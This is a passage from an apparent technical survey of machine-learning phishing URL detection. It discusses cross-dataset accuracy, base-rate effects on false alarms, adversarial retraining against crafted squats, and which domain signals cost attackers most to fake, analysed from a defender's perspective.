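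*Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* (Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom, 2024) found an even larger drop between two public datasets. Its XGBoost models used 20 features that both datasets recorded, mostly character counts. They scored 92% and 93% when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but 51% and 59% when tested on the other. The 51% was no better than guessing, and the 59% was worse than labelling every URL benign, which would have scored 65%.

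Part of that drop may have come from how the datasets recorded features. Most features had similar averages in both, but two differed sharply: whether the host was an IP address and whether Google had indexed the URL. If one dataset used 1 for "yes" and the other used 1 for "no", a model trained on the first would have treated "yes" as "no" in the second. Training on a mixture of both datasets brought accuracy back to 91%, but that doesn't show how well the model would do on a third dataset.

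An early version of Ismail and colleagues' email text classifier also did poorly outside its training data, detecting only 0.8% of real phishing emails from other collections. After they moved most of those collections into the training set and made other changes, the classifier detected 87.3% of the remaining emails.

Some URL models transfer better to other datasets. Tian and colleagues trained their URL2Graph++ model on the GramBeddings dataset and tested it on one from Kaggle. It detected 88% of the malicious URLs, and 92% of its warnings were correct. The accuracy of two older networks fell considerably, including that of CGAN, which had detected the most malicious URLs in the hyphen test at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Doing well on one kind of difficult test therefore didn't guarantee doing well on another. Public datasets can also share sources such as PhishTank, which makes a test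 between them easier than it appears.

### One phishing URL in 10,000

Even a classifier that performed as well in use as in the laboratory could produce mostly false alarms, because phishing is rare in real traffic. Suppose one URL in 10,000 is phishing, and a classifier has a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. A million URLs would contain 100 phishing URLs and 999,900 benign ones:

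| | Number of URLs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100 | 98 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 19,998 |

Only 98 of the 20,096 alerts, or about 0.5%, would be for malicious URLs. The classifier would still be 98% accurate, but a program that labelled every URL benign would be 99.99% accurate without detecting any malicious URLs.

In general, if π is the share of URLs that are phishing, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

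share of alerts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same classifier gives very different results as π changes:

| Setting | Phishing share | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced laboratory test | 50% | 98% |
| Highest share in the PhreshPhish benchmarks | 5% | 72% |
| Incoming mail, as estimated by Ismail and colleagues | 1% | 33% |
| Lowest share in the PhreshPhish benchmarks | 0.05% | 2.4% |
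| The example above | 0.01% | 0.5% |

*SOK* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about 300 papers on phishing and criticised the use of balanced datasets and unsuitable metrics. Balanced datasets are still in use. *PHISHREV+* (2026) uses a set of 11,430 URLs, exactly half of them phishing, and describes it as a standard benchmark. Separating training and test data by time doesn't solve this problem. The 2025 dataset described above is split this way, but 47% of its test URLs are malicious.

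Emmanuel and Oghie call their false-alarm rate of 1.26% "operationally acceptable". In the example, that rate would produce about 12,600 false alarms, and there are only 100 phishing URLs to catch, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be right.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. Raising detection from 98% to 100% adds only two correct alerts per million URLs, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.01% removes almost 19,900 wrong ones, so that about half of the remaining alerts would be correct. That share would still be 41% if the stricter threshold reduced detection to 70%. The most informative figure for a classifier that issues warnings directly is therefore its detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate.

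Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many malicious pages they detect at low false-alarm rates. *WebGuard++* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that use URLs, some of which also use the page's HTML. In one test, the paper's own model was 97.75% accurate, while the URL models PMANet and URLBERT were 97.60% and 97.35% accurate. But across the paper's tests at false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, its model detected between 1.1 and 7.9 times as many malicious pages as the other detectors.

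Measuring such low false-alarm rates requires many benign URLs. The test with those accuracy figures had about 1,000, so one false alarm meant a rate of 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 benign URLs with no false alarms.

### A rough filter in front of a better one

A false-alarm rate of 2% is far too high if each alert blocks a page, but it may be fine if an alert only triggers a second check. In the example, the URL classifier would send 20,096 of a million URLs to the second check. If each check took 1.64 seconds, like the lookups in the PhishDef study, checking those URLs one after another would take about nine hours, compared with 19 days for all million.

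If the second check detects 95% of the phishing it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign URLs, it would raise 93 correct alerts and 20 false ones, so 82% of the alerts would be right. The result would probably be worse in practice, because the two checks can make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a bank's genuine login page on an unfamiliar domain.

The second check can't catch phishing URLs that the URL classifier lets through, so attackers need only fool the classifier. In the URLBug tests, about 41% of the squats would have passed the median classifier and avoided a second check.

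A first stage can also clear URLs instead of flagging them. Ismail and colleagues' system accepts any URL on one of 10,000 popular domains in about 43 nanoseconds, without running any later checks. This prevents false alarms on those sites, but if the list includes a host that lets anyone publish, the system will accept every phishing page there. Dalton and colleagues found that legitimate services such as Vercel and Blogspot were among the most common domains in phishing URLs.

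The order of the detection stages also affects how many false alarms are acceptable. Emmanuel and Oghie check a blocklist first and use their classifier for everything else, so the classifier's false alarms go straight to the user. When a slower check follows the classifier, an operator can accept more false alarms and set a threshold that misses less phishing. The most useful measure is then the share of phishing URLs the classifier misses when it flags no more URLs than the second check can handle.

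## Does retraining on crafted URLs make classifiers robust?

Retraining on crafted URLs helps a classifier catch more of the URLs the same program makes from the same brands. It helps much less with brands missing from the training data. In the broadest test, about 80% of the crafted URLs that imitated less familiar shopping sites still got past the retrained classifiers.

### Worst variants and fixed batches

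In the strict sense, adversarial training means training a classifier on whichever variant of each URL currently fools it most. Write A(u) for the set of variants an attacker could make from a URL u, and y(u′) for the correct label of a variant u′. The loss L is large when the classifier f gives the correct label a low probability. Training looks for the settings θ that achieve

min over θ: Σ max over u′ in A(u): L(f(u′), y(u′))

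where the sum runs over all training URLs. The label depends on the variant because a squat made from a benign URL is malicious.

Suppose a phishing URL has three variants, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being malicious. With the usual logarithmic loss, their losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30. Adversarial training uses only the largest loss, 2.30, because an attacker would choose that variant. Each adjustment to the classifier may change which variant has the largest loss, so the program has to search again.

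Most URL studies do something simpler, usually called data augmentation. They run a URL-crafting program once, label its output malicious and add it to the training data:

min over θ: Σ L(f(u), y(u)) + Σ L(f(v), malicious)

Here v stands for each crafted URL in the batch. The batch never changes, so retraining on it doesn't force the classifier to handle variants that the program didn't produce.

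Searching for the worst variant of each training URL is slow. Maneriker and colleagues report that URLTran takes 0.36 milliseconds to score a URL, so scoring 550 variants (the number of names one edit away from "example") for each of a million training URLs would take about 55 hours, compared with five hours for their entire ordinary training run.

Neural networks can train on altered inputs without a list of variants, and Ismail and colleagues used this method for their email text classifier. The program finds the direction in which changing the input vectors raises the loss fastest, then moves them a distance of 0.01 that way. It trains on the ordinary loss plus half the loss on the shifted vectors. However, the shifted vectors usually don't correspond to any real text. For a URL classifier, they might represent a character halfway between "l" and "1", which nobody can register.

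### Retraining against URLBug

Sabir and colleagues tested data augmentation on 36 classifiers in the first version of their study. They added URLBug's squats of popular brands to the training data, then used the same program to craft 30,000 test URLs from 107 less popular brands, mostly shopping sites such as Alibaba, Target and JB Hi-Fi. The test therefore applied the same kinds of edits to new brands.

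Retraining reduced the attack's average success rate by 5.71 percentage points, from about 86% to 80%. It helped 31 of the 36 classifiers and made five worse, including one version of URLNet on which attack success rose by nearly 15%. Accuracy on ordinary URLs changed by less than 1% for almost all the classifiers, so testing only on ordinary URLs would not have revealed these changes in robustness.

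The success rate counts only crafted URLs, so a classifier can improve it by flagging more URLs of every kind. Sabir and colleagues also measured false alarms in the later version of the study, and their results suggest that this happened. After retraining, the traditional models missed fewer crafted URLs but raised more false alarms on genuine ones. The neural networks' miss rates hardly changed, and their false alarms rose too.

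Models that also used external features improved on both measures. This result probably overstates how well they would do against a real attacker, whose domain would have a registration date and name servers. The crafted domains were unregistered and had neither.

The later version also tested an ensemble, which combines several classifiers in the hope that they make different mistakes. Sabir and colleagues used stacking, training a logistic regression to combine the outputs of an LSTM and the models with external features into a single verdict.

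| Test of the stacked ensemble | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on ordinary URLs | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Crafted URLs imitating popular brands | 32% | 20% | 0.088 |
| Crafted URLs imitating the 107 other sites | 92% | 0% | 0.009 |

The perfect score is suspicious because the best component model had an MCC of about 0.96 on ordinary URLs. A common cause of such scores is training the combining model on its components' outputs for the same URLs the components were trained on, which makes the components look far more reliable than they are.

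Even on popular brands, the ensemble's MCC was only 0.088, equal to the median for the models with external features. One of those models, a logistic regression, scored 0.302 on its own. On the less familiar sites, the ensemble raised no false alarms because it labelled almost everything benign, including all the genuine pages.

### Learning brands instead of deception

A squat is deceptive because it resembles a brand's domain but doesn't belong to the brand. A lexical classifier receives only the squat, not the brand's domain. When it trains on many misspellings of Netflix labelled "malicious", it can reduce its loss by learning to associate fragments such as "etflx" and "netfl1" with that label, but those fragments don't help it recognise a misspelling of Woolworths.

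Some of what a retrained classifier learns applies to other brands, because URLBug makes the same kinds of edit to every name. The classifier can learn to flag added hyphens or the top-level domains URLBug uses, whichever company the URL imitates. Legitimate businesses also use some of these hyphens and domains, which may be why false alarms rose along with detections.

This would also explain why so much of the attack still worked after retraining, since a classifier can't recognise a one-letter edit without the original spelling to compare it with. Training on more brands would help protect those brands, but not others.

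The test has its own weaknesses. Its 30,000 URLs came from only 107 sites, so many of them are near-copies of one another. Some of the site names, such as Wish and Target, are also ordinary words. Changing one letter of "wish" could produce "fish", and a classifier that called that name benign would count as fooled.

### URLTran and familiar edits

Maneriker and colleagues report a much better result for URLTran. They altered about half the URLs in their training, validation and test sets, and kept the originals as well. Each altered URL received one of three edits, chosen at random:

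| Edit | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace one character of the domain with a Latin or Cyrillic look-alike | phishing |
| Put hyphens between the English words in the domain | phishing |
| Change the order of the query parameters | unchanged |

The original URLTran did much worse on the altered test set than on the ordinary one. Retraining on altered URLs reversed the drop, and the retrained model even outperformed the original. Maneriker and colleagues conclude that URLTran "can adapt to novel attacks", but the attacks were new only to the original model, since the retraining data included all three edits.

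The improvement may also be weak evidence that the model detects real phishing better. The ordinary test set had 1,775,413 benign URLs and 8,742 phishing URLs. Applying the published recipe to all of it would turn up to 296,000 benign URLs into look-alike examples, and many more into hyphenated ones. Unaltered phishing URLs would then be only a few percent of the malicious class. A model could score very well by learning that a stray Cyrillic letter means phishing, without getting better at detecting the phishing URLs people encounter.

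Adding altered URLs also makes the training set bigger, which can help by itself. In their hyphen test, Tian and colleagues didn't train the models on any altered URLs. Increasing the ordinary training data from 9,600 to 40,000 URLs still raised the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 38% to 80% for the CGAN network and from 68% to 79% for their own URL2Graph++ model. A fair test of retraining would therefore compare it with adding the same number of ordinary URLs.

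### Training data from generators

Other researchers have used generative models to produce the extra training data. Anand, Gorde and colleagues (2018), in *Phishing URL Detection with Oversampling based on Text Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a GAN to oversample phishing URLs, adding artificial examples to make up for a shortage of real ones. Defending against an attacker who adapts is a different problem. Valentim, Drago and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Phishing Squatting Detection with GANs*, proposed using GANs to catch new squatting attacks that blocklists miss.

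*Adversarial Autoencoder Data Synthesis for Enhancing Machine Learning-Based Phishing Detection Algorithms* (2023) used two kinds of generator, trained on ten public datasets, to produce artificial phishing and legitimate samples. It reports that classifiers trained on larger datasets with correctly labelled artificial samples resisted attacks better. But the generators were designed to make samples indistinguishable from existing ones, so good results on those samples are weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle an attacker who tries something unlike the existing data. The same problem affects DeepPhish, whose developers retrained their detector to handle DeepPhish's output but published no new miss rate.

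The phrase "adversarial training" can also cause confusion, because it describes how a GAN's two networks compete. Robic–Butez and Win (2019), in *Detection of Phishing websites using Generative Adversarial Network*, used a GAN's discriminator as the phishing detector and reported up to 94% accuracy. *Generative adversarial network-based phishing URL detection with variational autoencoder and transformer* reports 97.75% on a million URLs for a similar design. Both figures measure how accurately the detector separates phishing from legitimate examples, not how well it resists evasion.

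### Attacks left out of training

Defenders can't know which attack will come next, so the most useful test uses an attack left out of the classifier's training. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, ran such a test on classifiers that detect machine-generated domain names used by malware. They implemented 32 attacks that exploit full knowledge of the model, and 19 of them raised the miss rate of unhardened classifiers to almost 100%. They then trained classifiers on all but one group of attacks, tested them on the omitted group, and repeated this for each group.

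Their training combined shifted vectors with real domain names. Because a shifted vector may not match any name that can be registered, a program converted each one into a valid name and checked that the name still fooled the classifier. They report that this training made the classifiers significantly more robust and also improved detection of ordinary malware domains.

Phishing is harder in one respect, because the classifier may need to know which domains belong to which brand. Malware domains don't have to resemble a brand, so the classifier can learn what machine-made names look like without that knowledge. Drichel and colleagues also warn against training only on small edits, because an attacker can evade the hardened classifier by making larger ones.

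| Study | What the classifiers detect | Was the test attack different from the training attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabir and colleagues, both versions | phishing URLs | same edits, different brands |
| Maneriker and colleagues | phishing URLs | same edits, different URLs |
| Drichel and colleagues | malware domain names | yes, a different group of attacks |

More recent work on URLs hasn't filled the gap. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reports that adversarial training made phishing classifiers substantially more robust with little loss of accuracy. The classifiers take measurements of a URL's structure as input, and both training and testing included controlled changes to those measurements. A few of the measurements accounted for much of the classifiers' confidence and vulnerability. The results don't establish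 whether an attacker could register URLs with the altered values.

Ismail and colleagues also added random character noise and digit-for-letter substitutions to the training messages for their email classifier. They check it with twelve rewrites that preserve a message's meaning, and require that if the classifier catches a phishing message, it also catches every rewritten version. This is stricter than requiring a high average score. But the same team chose the training noise and the rewrites, so the test mainly covers tricks they had anticipated. It also applies to message text, not URLs.

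Some papers report robustness without special training. *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection* does so for a model that uses a site's IP address along with its URL. The crafted test URLs had no servers, so the researchers calculated a fake address for each one from a hash of its text. Such addresses would be scattered almost at random, unlike those of real websites, so the model could have detected many crafted URLs by their addresses. It wouldn't have that advantage against a criminal using an ordinary host.

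### When the brand owns the lookalike

Suppose the company behind example.com runs a loyalty scheme at `example-rewards[.]com`. A program that joins brand names to common words would generate exactly the same domain and label it malicious. If the training data contains k crafted copies of this string and m genuine ones, the score that minimises the usual logarithmic loss is

k / (k + m)

With nine crafted copies and one genuine URL in the training data, the classifier should give the company's own site a 0.9 probability of being malicious. That probability depends on how many crafted URLs the researcher added, not on how often criminals use such names.

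According to figures from Sabir and colleagues, at least 17% of the registered URLBug domains belonged to the imitated brand or had been registered through a brand-protection company. They tested the classifiers only on unregistered names, so the tests couldn't reveal false alarms on a brand's own lookalike domains. The hyphen rule can also mistake a brand's own domain for an imitation, since Credit Suisse's genuine address was credit-suisse.com.

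Many classifiers were biased against famous brands before any retraining. Sabir and colleagues checked 400 genuine URLs from popular phishing targets and found that eXpose flagged 50% of them and URLNet 20%. Retraining on thousands of crafted URLs that contain the same brand names, all labelled "malicious", would tend to strengthen that bias.

Labels also matter in malware detection. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that training on altered malware files made a classifier harder to evade when the files were correctly labeled, but badly damaged it when they were mislabeled. Malware researchers can start from a file they know is malicious, but an unregistered domain has no correct label yet, because the label depends on who buys the domain.

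A developer can reduce the problem by removing each brand's own domains from the crafted set and adding them to the benign examples. This requires an up-to-date record of those domains. Sabir and colleagues suggest checking flagged URLs against a list of genuine sites, but point out that such a list needs frequent updates and doesn't scale well.

### Normalising the URL first

Some edits don't need retraining, because a program can undo them before classification. The path `/%63ur%65` is another way to write `/cure`, and a browser treats the host names EXAMPLE.com and example.com as the same. If a program N converts all such spellings to one standard form, then

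N(u) = N(u′) implies f(N(u)) = f(N(u′))

for any classifier f. The attacker gains nothing from these edits, however poor the classifier is. Sorting the query parameters alphabetically would likewise make URLTran's third edit harmless, without any extra training examples.

Normalizing URLs before classification works for disguises that leave the destination unchanged. It can make squats harder to detect, because it can remove the misspelling that is evidence of the squat. Drichel and colleagues describe a defence for ordinary text that corrects spelling mistakes before classification. A spelling corrector that turned `exmple[.]com` into example.com would hide the fraud from the classifier. Confusable skeletons have the same problem, so they are useful only if the program also keeps the original name and checks whether the two differ.

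Removing parts of the input can also discard useful evidence. Drichel and colleagues describe malware-domain classifiers that attackers could fool by adding "www." or changing the top-level domain. A new classifier trained on only the part of the name that someone has to register was much less vulnerable to these tricks but far less accurate. Combining it with a classifier that used the full name restored the accuracy.

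### Monotonic models

A monotonic model guarantees that increasing a chosen feature never lowers the malicious score. For a feature j and a score F, the requirement is

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

To stop attackers from improving their score by adding features to a URL, the classifier must never treat a URL as safer because of an added feature. This must hold for every possible input, including ones unlike the training data. For example, if a bag-of-words model has no negative weights, adding harmless words to the path can't make a URL look safer.

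*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) tested monotonic models on 422,672 samples from a dataset of Twitter spam links. The models' scores had to rise with seven features that measure how much spammers reuse servers and redirecting sites.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 99.0% | 1.5% |
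| Monotonic XGBoost | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 98.8% | 2.9% |
| Linear model with no negative weights | 93.2% | 18.6% |

The guarantee barely reduced XGBoost's performance. But the 25 features describe redirection chains, hosting and tweets, not the characters of a URL, so the result doesn't carry over directly to lexical classifiers. The linear model, which is the closest to the bag-of-words example, performed badly. It can't use the constrained features as evidence that a URL is benign, so it has less information for classifying URLs.

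Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training to teach neural networks monotonicity and other properties. On the Twitter links, they found inputs that broke the intended property for each of these networks. Adversarial training checks only points near the training examples, so it can leave failures elsewhere.

For URL text, monotonicity helps against padding but not against most squats. An attacker can shorten a URL, drop a hyphen or leave out a letter, and these changes lower feature values instead of raising them. The guarantee is more valuable for features that are hard to change, and cost-aware training builds on this idea.

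### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed edit to a given input can change the classifier's answer. Researchers developed most of these methods for images, where an edit is a small change in brightness. Sabir and colleagues found that text methods mostly cover synonym swaps, which rarely produce a deceptive URL. Sabir and colleagues, Tian and colleagues in 2025, and the 2026 *Empirical Analysis* all left certified methods for URLs to future work.

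Scoring every variant can prove a classifier robust to very small edits. At URLTran's speed, scoring the 550 names one edit away from "example" would take about a fifth of a second, and the roughly 150,000 names two edits away about a minute. There are far too many combosquats to check this way.

The usual certificate is also unsuited to squats, because it guarantees that similar inputs get the same label. That stops an attacker from escaping detection by making a small edit to a phishing URL. But if a classifier correctly labels paypal.com benign, a certificate covering one edit would guarantee that it also labels `paypa1[.]com` benign.

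A developer could instead require the classifier to accept the brand's exact name and flag every name one edit away. The developer could check this by scoring every variant, but a classifier that met the requirement would raise the same false alarms as an edit-distance filter.

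## Which signals cost an attacker most to fake?

A long history of ordinary visitors is probably the hardest signal to fake, because it takes months and real people. A domain's age also takes time but little money. An attacker can change anything in the URL text for free or, at most, for the price of one new registration. But an attacker who breaks into an old, legitimate website gets its visitors, age, network and certificate, so even the signals that take time to build stop only some phishers.

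| Signal | Who sets it | Cost or delay of changing it | Cheapest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path text | whoever runs the server | nothing | a plain path such as `/news/` |
| Subdomain | the holder of the domain | nothing | leaving the brand out |
| Domain name | the attacker, from the names still free | a new registration, often $2 or less | a hacked site or a free host's subdomain |
| Top-level domain | the attacker, from those on sale | a new registration, from $0.78 | paying a few dollars more for .com |
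| Domain age | the registry, which records the date | a day of waiting for each day of age | a hacked site or a second-hand domain |
| Registrar | the attacker | a new registration or a transfer fee | an account with a large, respectable registrar |
| Hosting address and network | the hosting company the attacker picks | a new server, or free hosting | shared hosting, where honest sites use the same address |
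| Name servers | the holder of the domain | usually free, within hours | the registrar's standard ones |
| Certificate | a certificate authority, on request | usually free, within minutes | the certificate of a hacked site or free host |
| Traffic history | the site's visitors | months of real visits | a hacked site or a popular free host |

For the ICANN-funded study *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues looked up what registrars were charging for 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. Prices ranged from $0.78 to $69, and nearly half the domains cost $2 or less. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) gives an average of $4.71 for the phishing domains and $8.62 for a comparison group of benign ones.

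Waiting for domains to age adds little to a phisher's costs. A phisher who uses one domain a day and wants each to be 90 days old needs a stock of 90, which costs $180 at $2 each. After the first 90 days, they still buy one domain a day, so their running costs don't rise. They don't pay for renewals either, because the initial fee normally covers a year.

Buying an old domain avoids the wait for a new one to age, but prices vary widely. Sabir and colleagues found that one of URLBug's candidate names, `abobank[.]com`, was on sale for $5,090. An old name that resembles no brand could be much cheaper.

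It is unclear how many phishers let a domain age before using it. Nosyk and colleagues counted a domain as maliciously registered only if a blocklist added it within 90 days of registration, so they excluded phishers who waited longer. Attackers have little reason to wait if filters ignore domain age.

### What attracts phishers to a registrar?

Nosyk and colleagues wanted to know why phishing domains cluster at certain registrars and top-level domains. They collected 73 features of the registrars' prices, services and checks, then reduced them to 14 for a statistical model. The model estimates the number of phishing domains at each of 1,066 combinations of registrar and top-level domain:

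log(expected number) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by eᵇ. For discounts in dollars, b is 0.40, and e⁰·⁴⁰ is about 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more phishing domains. A dollar off the ordinary price goes with an increase of only 6.6% in the study's results, although its abstract applies the 49% figure to any reduction in the registration fee.

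| Feature of the registrar or top-level domain | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Software interface for registering domains or opening accounts | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Free certificates | 81% fewer |

Some of these figures are based on little data. Free hosting was available for only 254 of the phishing registrations and free certificates for only 235. The last row probably reflects something else about the few registrars that offered free certificates, since the certificates themselves would be unlikely to deter phishers. ICANN stresses that the percentages are correlations and don't show that a feature causes abuse.

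The model also has no feature for how many benign domains each registrar sells. A discount that attracts all kinds of buyers will therefore raise the count of phishing domains, even if their share of registrations stays the same. A second model addresses this by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 benign ones. In that model, each dollar of discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by only 1.3%, and registration restrictions lower those odds by 19%.

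A classifier has to judge a single domain, so the second model is the relevant one. A $10 discount would raise the odds of phishing by about 14%, far too little to justify a warning. The first model is more useful to registrars that want to know which of their services phishers use.

Restrictions can also move phishing elsewhere without reducing it. Nosyk and colleagues describe how spammers switched to other top-level domains when China's .cn registry began to require documents and raised its lowest price from about $0.15 to $10. Identity checks don't always work either. ICANN notes that .dk and .cn both require them, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused.

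Few registrars check the name itself. Nosyk and colleagues added names such as "facebook-login-page" to registrars' shopping baskets, without buying them, and only two registrars refused. Another registrar displayed an automatically generated blurb recommending the name for an official Facebook login page. No registrar rejected a random string of 20 characters.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a website and check that the server is entitled to the name in the address. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, an authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to publish a code there. The phisher who owns check7[.]example can pass this check without lying, so a valid certificate is almost no evidence that a site is legitimate. Nosyk and colleagues cite an estimate that 77.6% of phishing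 sites had one in August 2020.

Certificates are more useful to defenders as an early warning. Authorities add the certificates they issue to public lists called certificate transparency logs, and major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging. A phisher who wants a page to open without a browser warning therefore usually has to reveal the page's host name in these logs, often before sending the first message. The logs can also reveal subdomains, so a defender could find `paypal.com.check7[.]example` there but not in a list of registered domains.

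An attacker can keep the brand name out of Certificate Transparency logs with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name that differs only in its first label. A certificate for `*.com.check7[.]example` would cover `paypal.com.check7[.]example` without containing the name PayPal. Free hosts often use one wildcard certificate for all their customers, so a new phishing subdomain there adds nothing to the logs. A phishing page on a hacked site uses the site's existing certificate, and the logs never contain paths.

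Once a name appears in a log, a detector still has to classify it, using the string, the certificate's contents or other signals. *Unmasking the Phishermen* reports that Torroledo and colleagues used 30 certificate features and that 89.63% of their warnings for phishing and malware domains were correct. That figure would be lower in a stream with a smaller share of malicious domains, and it doesn't measure how much warning time the logs provide.

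The same paper describes a detector by Hason and colleagues, who rank its nine features by how well they resist manipulation. They rate consecutive characters in the domain name as robust, and a domain's lifetime and number of IP addresses as only semi-robust. That order seems wrong for phishing, because an attacker can choose the characters of a new domain for free but has to wait or pay to change its lifetime.

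### Detectors that look up the domain

In *Identifying Suspicious URLs*, Ma, Saul and colleagues (2009) built a system that looked up each URL as it arrived. It collected the registration record, the hosting address and network, the country, the connection speed and any blocklist entries, along with the words in the URL. A webmail provider supplied 6,000 to 7,500 malicious URLs a day, and Yahoo's web directory supplied the benign ones. Over 100 days, the system processed nearly two million URLs and was up to 99% accurate.

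The classifier adjusted its weights after every URL instead of retraining once a day. It made larger changes to the weights of features that had rarely appeared, which let it learn quickly about new attackers. For example, one company name appeared in the registration records of 27 spam sites, and one block of addresses hosted 16 spam sites from the same marketing company. By day 100, the system had 2.9 million features, of which 917,776 came from registration records, more than from any other source.

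Much of that information is now easy to hide. Registrars offer privacy services that keep the owner's name out of public records, and these were available free for 96.6% of the phishing registrations in the INFERMAL data. A detector can still obtain the registration date and registrar, but it often can't link 27 domains to the same owner.

The 99% also came from a favourable test. The dataset had two benign URLs for every malicious one, although the abstract calls it balanced, so labelling every URL benign would have scored about 67%. The classifier could also consult blocklists that already contained 55% of the malicious URLs. The directory's editors tended to list established sites, so age probably separated benign from malicious URLs better than it would among the links people receive.

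*PREDATOR* (2016) classifies domains even earlier, at registration. It relies on the fact that criminals need many domains, so they tend to register them in bursts and give them similar names (CircleID, *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration*, 2016). On five months of .com and .net registrations, *PREDATOR* detected 70% of the malicious domains at a false-alarm rate of 0.35%, typically days or weeks before blocklists did.

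If 5,000 of 100,000 new domains were malicious, *PREDATOR* would flag 3,500 of them and about 330 legitimate domains, so 91% of its warnings would be correct. If only 1,000 were malicious, 67% would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates. That is too low for blocking domains automatically but high enough for choosing which ones to check further.

An attacker can avoid this kind of detection by registering domains one at a time under unrelated names. Nosyk and colleagues cite an argument that spreading registrations over many days, with pauses in between, could evade such models. The attacker would lose any bulk discount, but only five of the 31 registrars in the study offered one.

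Unit 42 describes a later system that also uses registration records. It looks for domains registered in batches and for registrars and name servers with a history of abuse. The company, which sells the system, says it finds malicious domains an average of 9.25 days earlier than a public URL scanner. That comparison doesn't show how many domains both miss.

All these detectors miss hacked sites, because honest owners registered the domains long ago and a check at registration finds nothing suspicious. *Interactive Website Filter for Safe Web Browsing* makes the same criticism of an earlier system by Ma's team, which ignores page content and so will treat a malicious page on a hacked domain as benign unless a blocklist already includes it.

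### Did URLBug test the signals or their absence?

Sabir and colleagues most directly compared classifiers with and without external features on crafted URLs. They gave some models 15 features from outside the URL, including the domain's registration and expiry dates, its country, how many name servers and mail servers it had, and whether it had a valid certificate. On URLs with an edited domain, these models had a median miss rate of 27.94%. The median was above 90% for every group of models that used only the URL text.

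The lookups took an average of 16 seconds per URL. Running them one after another for the 193,386 training URLs would have taken about 36 days, so the researchers ran them in parallel. Sixteen seconds is too long for a browser to delay each page, but a mail filter could run the lookups on the few URLs that a faster model flags as suspicious.

The table combines the results for all kinds of edit. Each classifier used measurements of the string, first alone and then with the external features.

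| Classifier | Miss rate, string only | Miss rate, with external features | False-alarm rate, string only | False-alarm rate, with external features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.36% | 30.77% | 28.67% | 26.15% |
| XGBoost | 71.54% | 34.74% | 27.96% | 22.26% |
| Decision tree | 48.47% | 47.48% | 32.62% | 26.15% |
| Logistic regression | 48.86% | 2.42% | 40.50% | 40.99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.31% | 10.99% | 25.81% | 2.47% |

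The improvement is large, but the attack domains were unregistered, as in the retraining tests. Of the 15 external features, 14 would therefore be empty or negative for every attack URL. The other feature records whether the domain is on a spam blocklist, and unregistered domains normally aren't.

A rule that flagged every domain without a server would have caught nearly all the attack URLs and passed nearly all the genuine brand pages, which were live and had full records. But it would miss real phishing pages, because they need a server.

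The classifiers could easily have learned something close to that rule. Part of their training data dated from 2016, and phishing sites rarely stay online for long. Many of the phishing examples had probably gone offline before the researchers looked up their records, so empty records would have been a good sign of phishing in training.

The nearest-neighbours result fits this explanation, because the classifier labels a URL by its most similar training examples, and a URL with empty records will tend to match others with empty records. On an even mix of attack URLs and genuine pages, its error rates would give an MCC of 0.87, compared with 0.15 for eXpose. But missing data can't fully explain the results, because the decision tree had the same features and still missed 47% of the attack URLs.

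A real attacker's domain would have a server, name servers and usually a certificate. It would often be only a few days old, so external features should still help. But the fall from above 90% to 28% probably overstates how much they help. A better test would use squats that criminals had already registered, or put harmless pages on a sample of the crafted domains. At URLBug's median price, registering 100 crafted domains would cost about $1,200.

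### Addresses that no website could have

The detector in *IP-Augmented Multi-Modal Malicious URL Detection* combines a transformer's representation of the URL with the site's IP address. In principle, the address should help, because some hosting companies tolerate criminals and an attacker who wants a network with a better reputation has to move the site.

The robustness test doesn't measure that benefit, because its 40,000 crafted URLs had only fake, almost random IP addresses calculated from a hash of each URL. Ordinary websites can't use addresses from 224.0.0.0 upwards, which are reserved for other purposes. These make up an eighth of all possible addresses (32 of the 256 values for the first number), so about 5,000 of the crafted URLs probably had one.

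The paper's statistics match the prediction. The malicious part of the test collection has 4,990 URLs with IP addresses whose first number is 224 or more, and the benign part has none. In the paper's main dataset, which has no crafted URLs, only 12 of 399,923 malicious URLs have such an address. A filter that checked for these addresses could therefore have caught about an eighth of the crafted URLs with no false alarms. Many of the other random addresses would belong to networks that host few websites, which could have given the model further clues.

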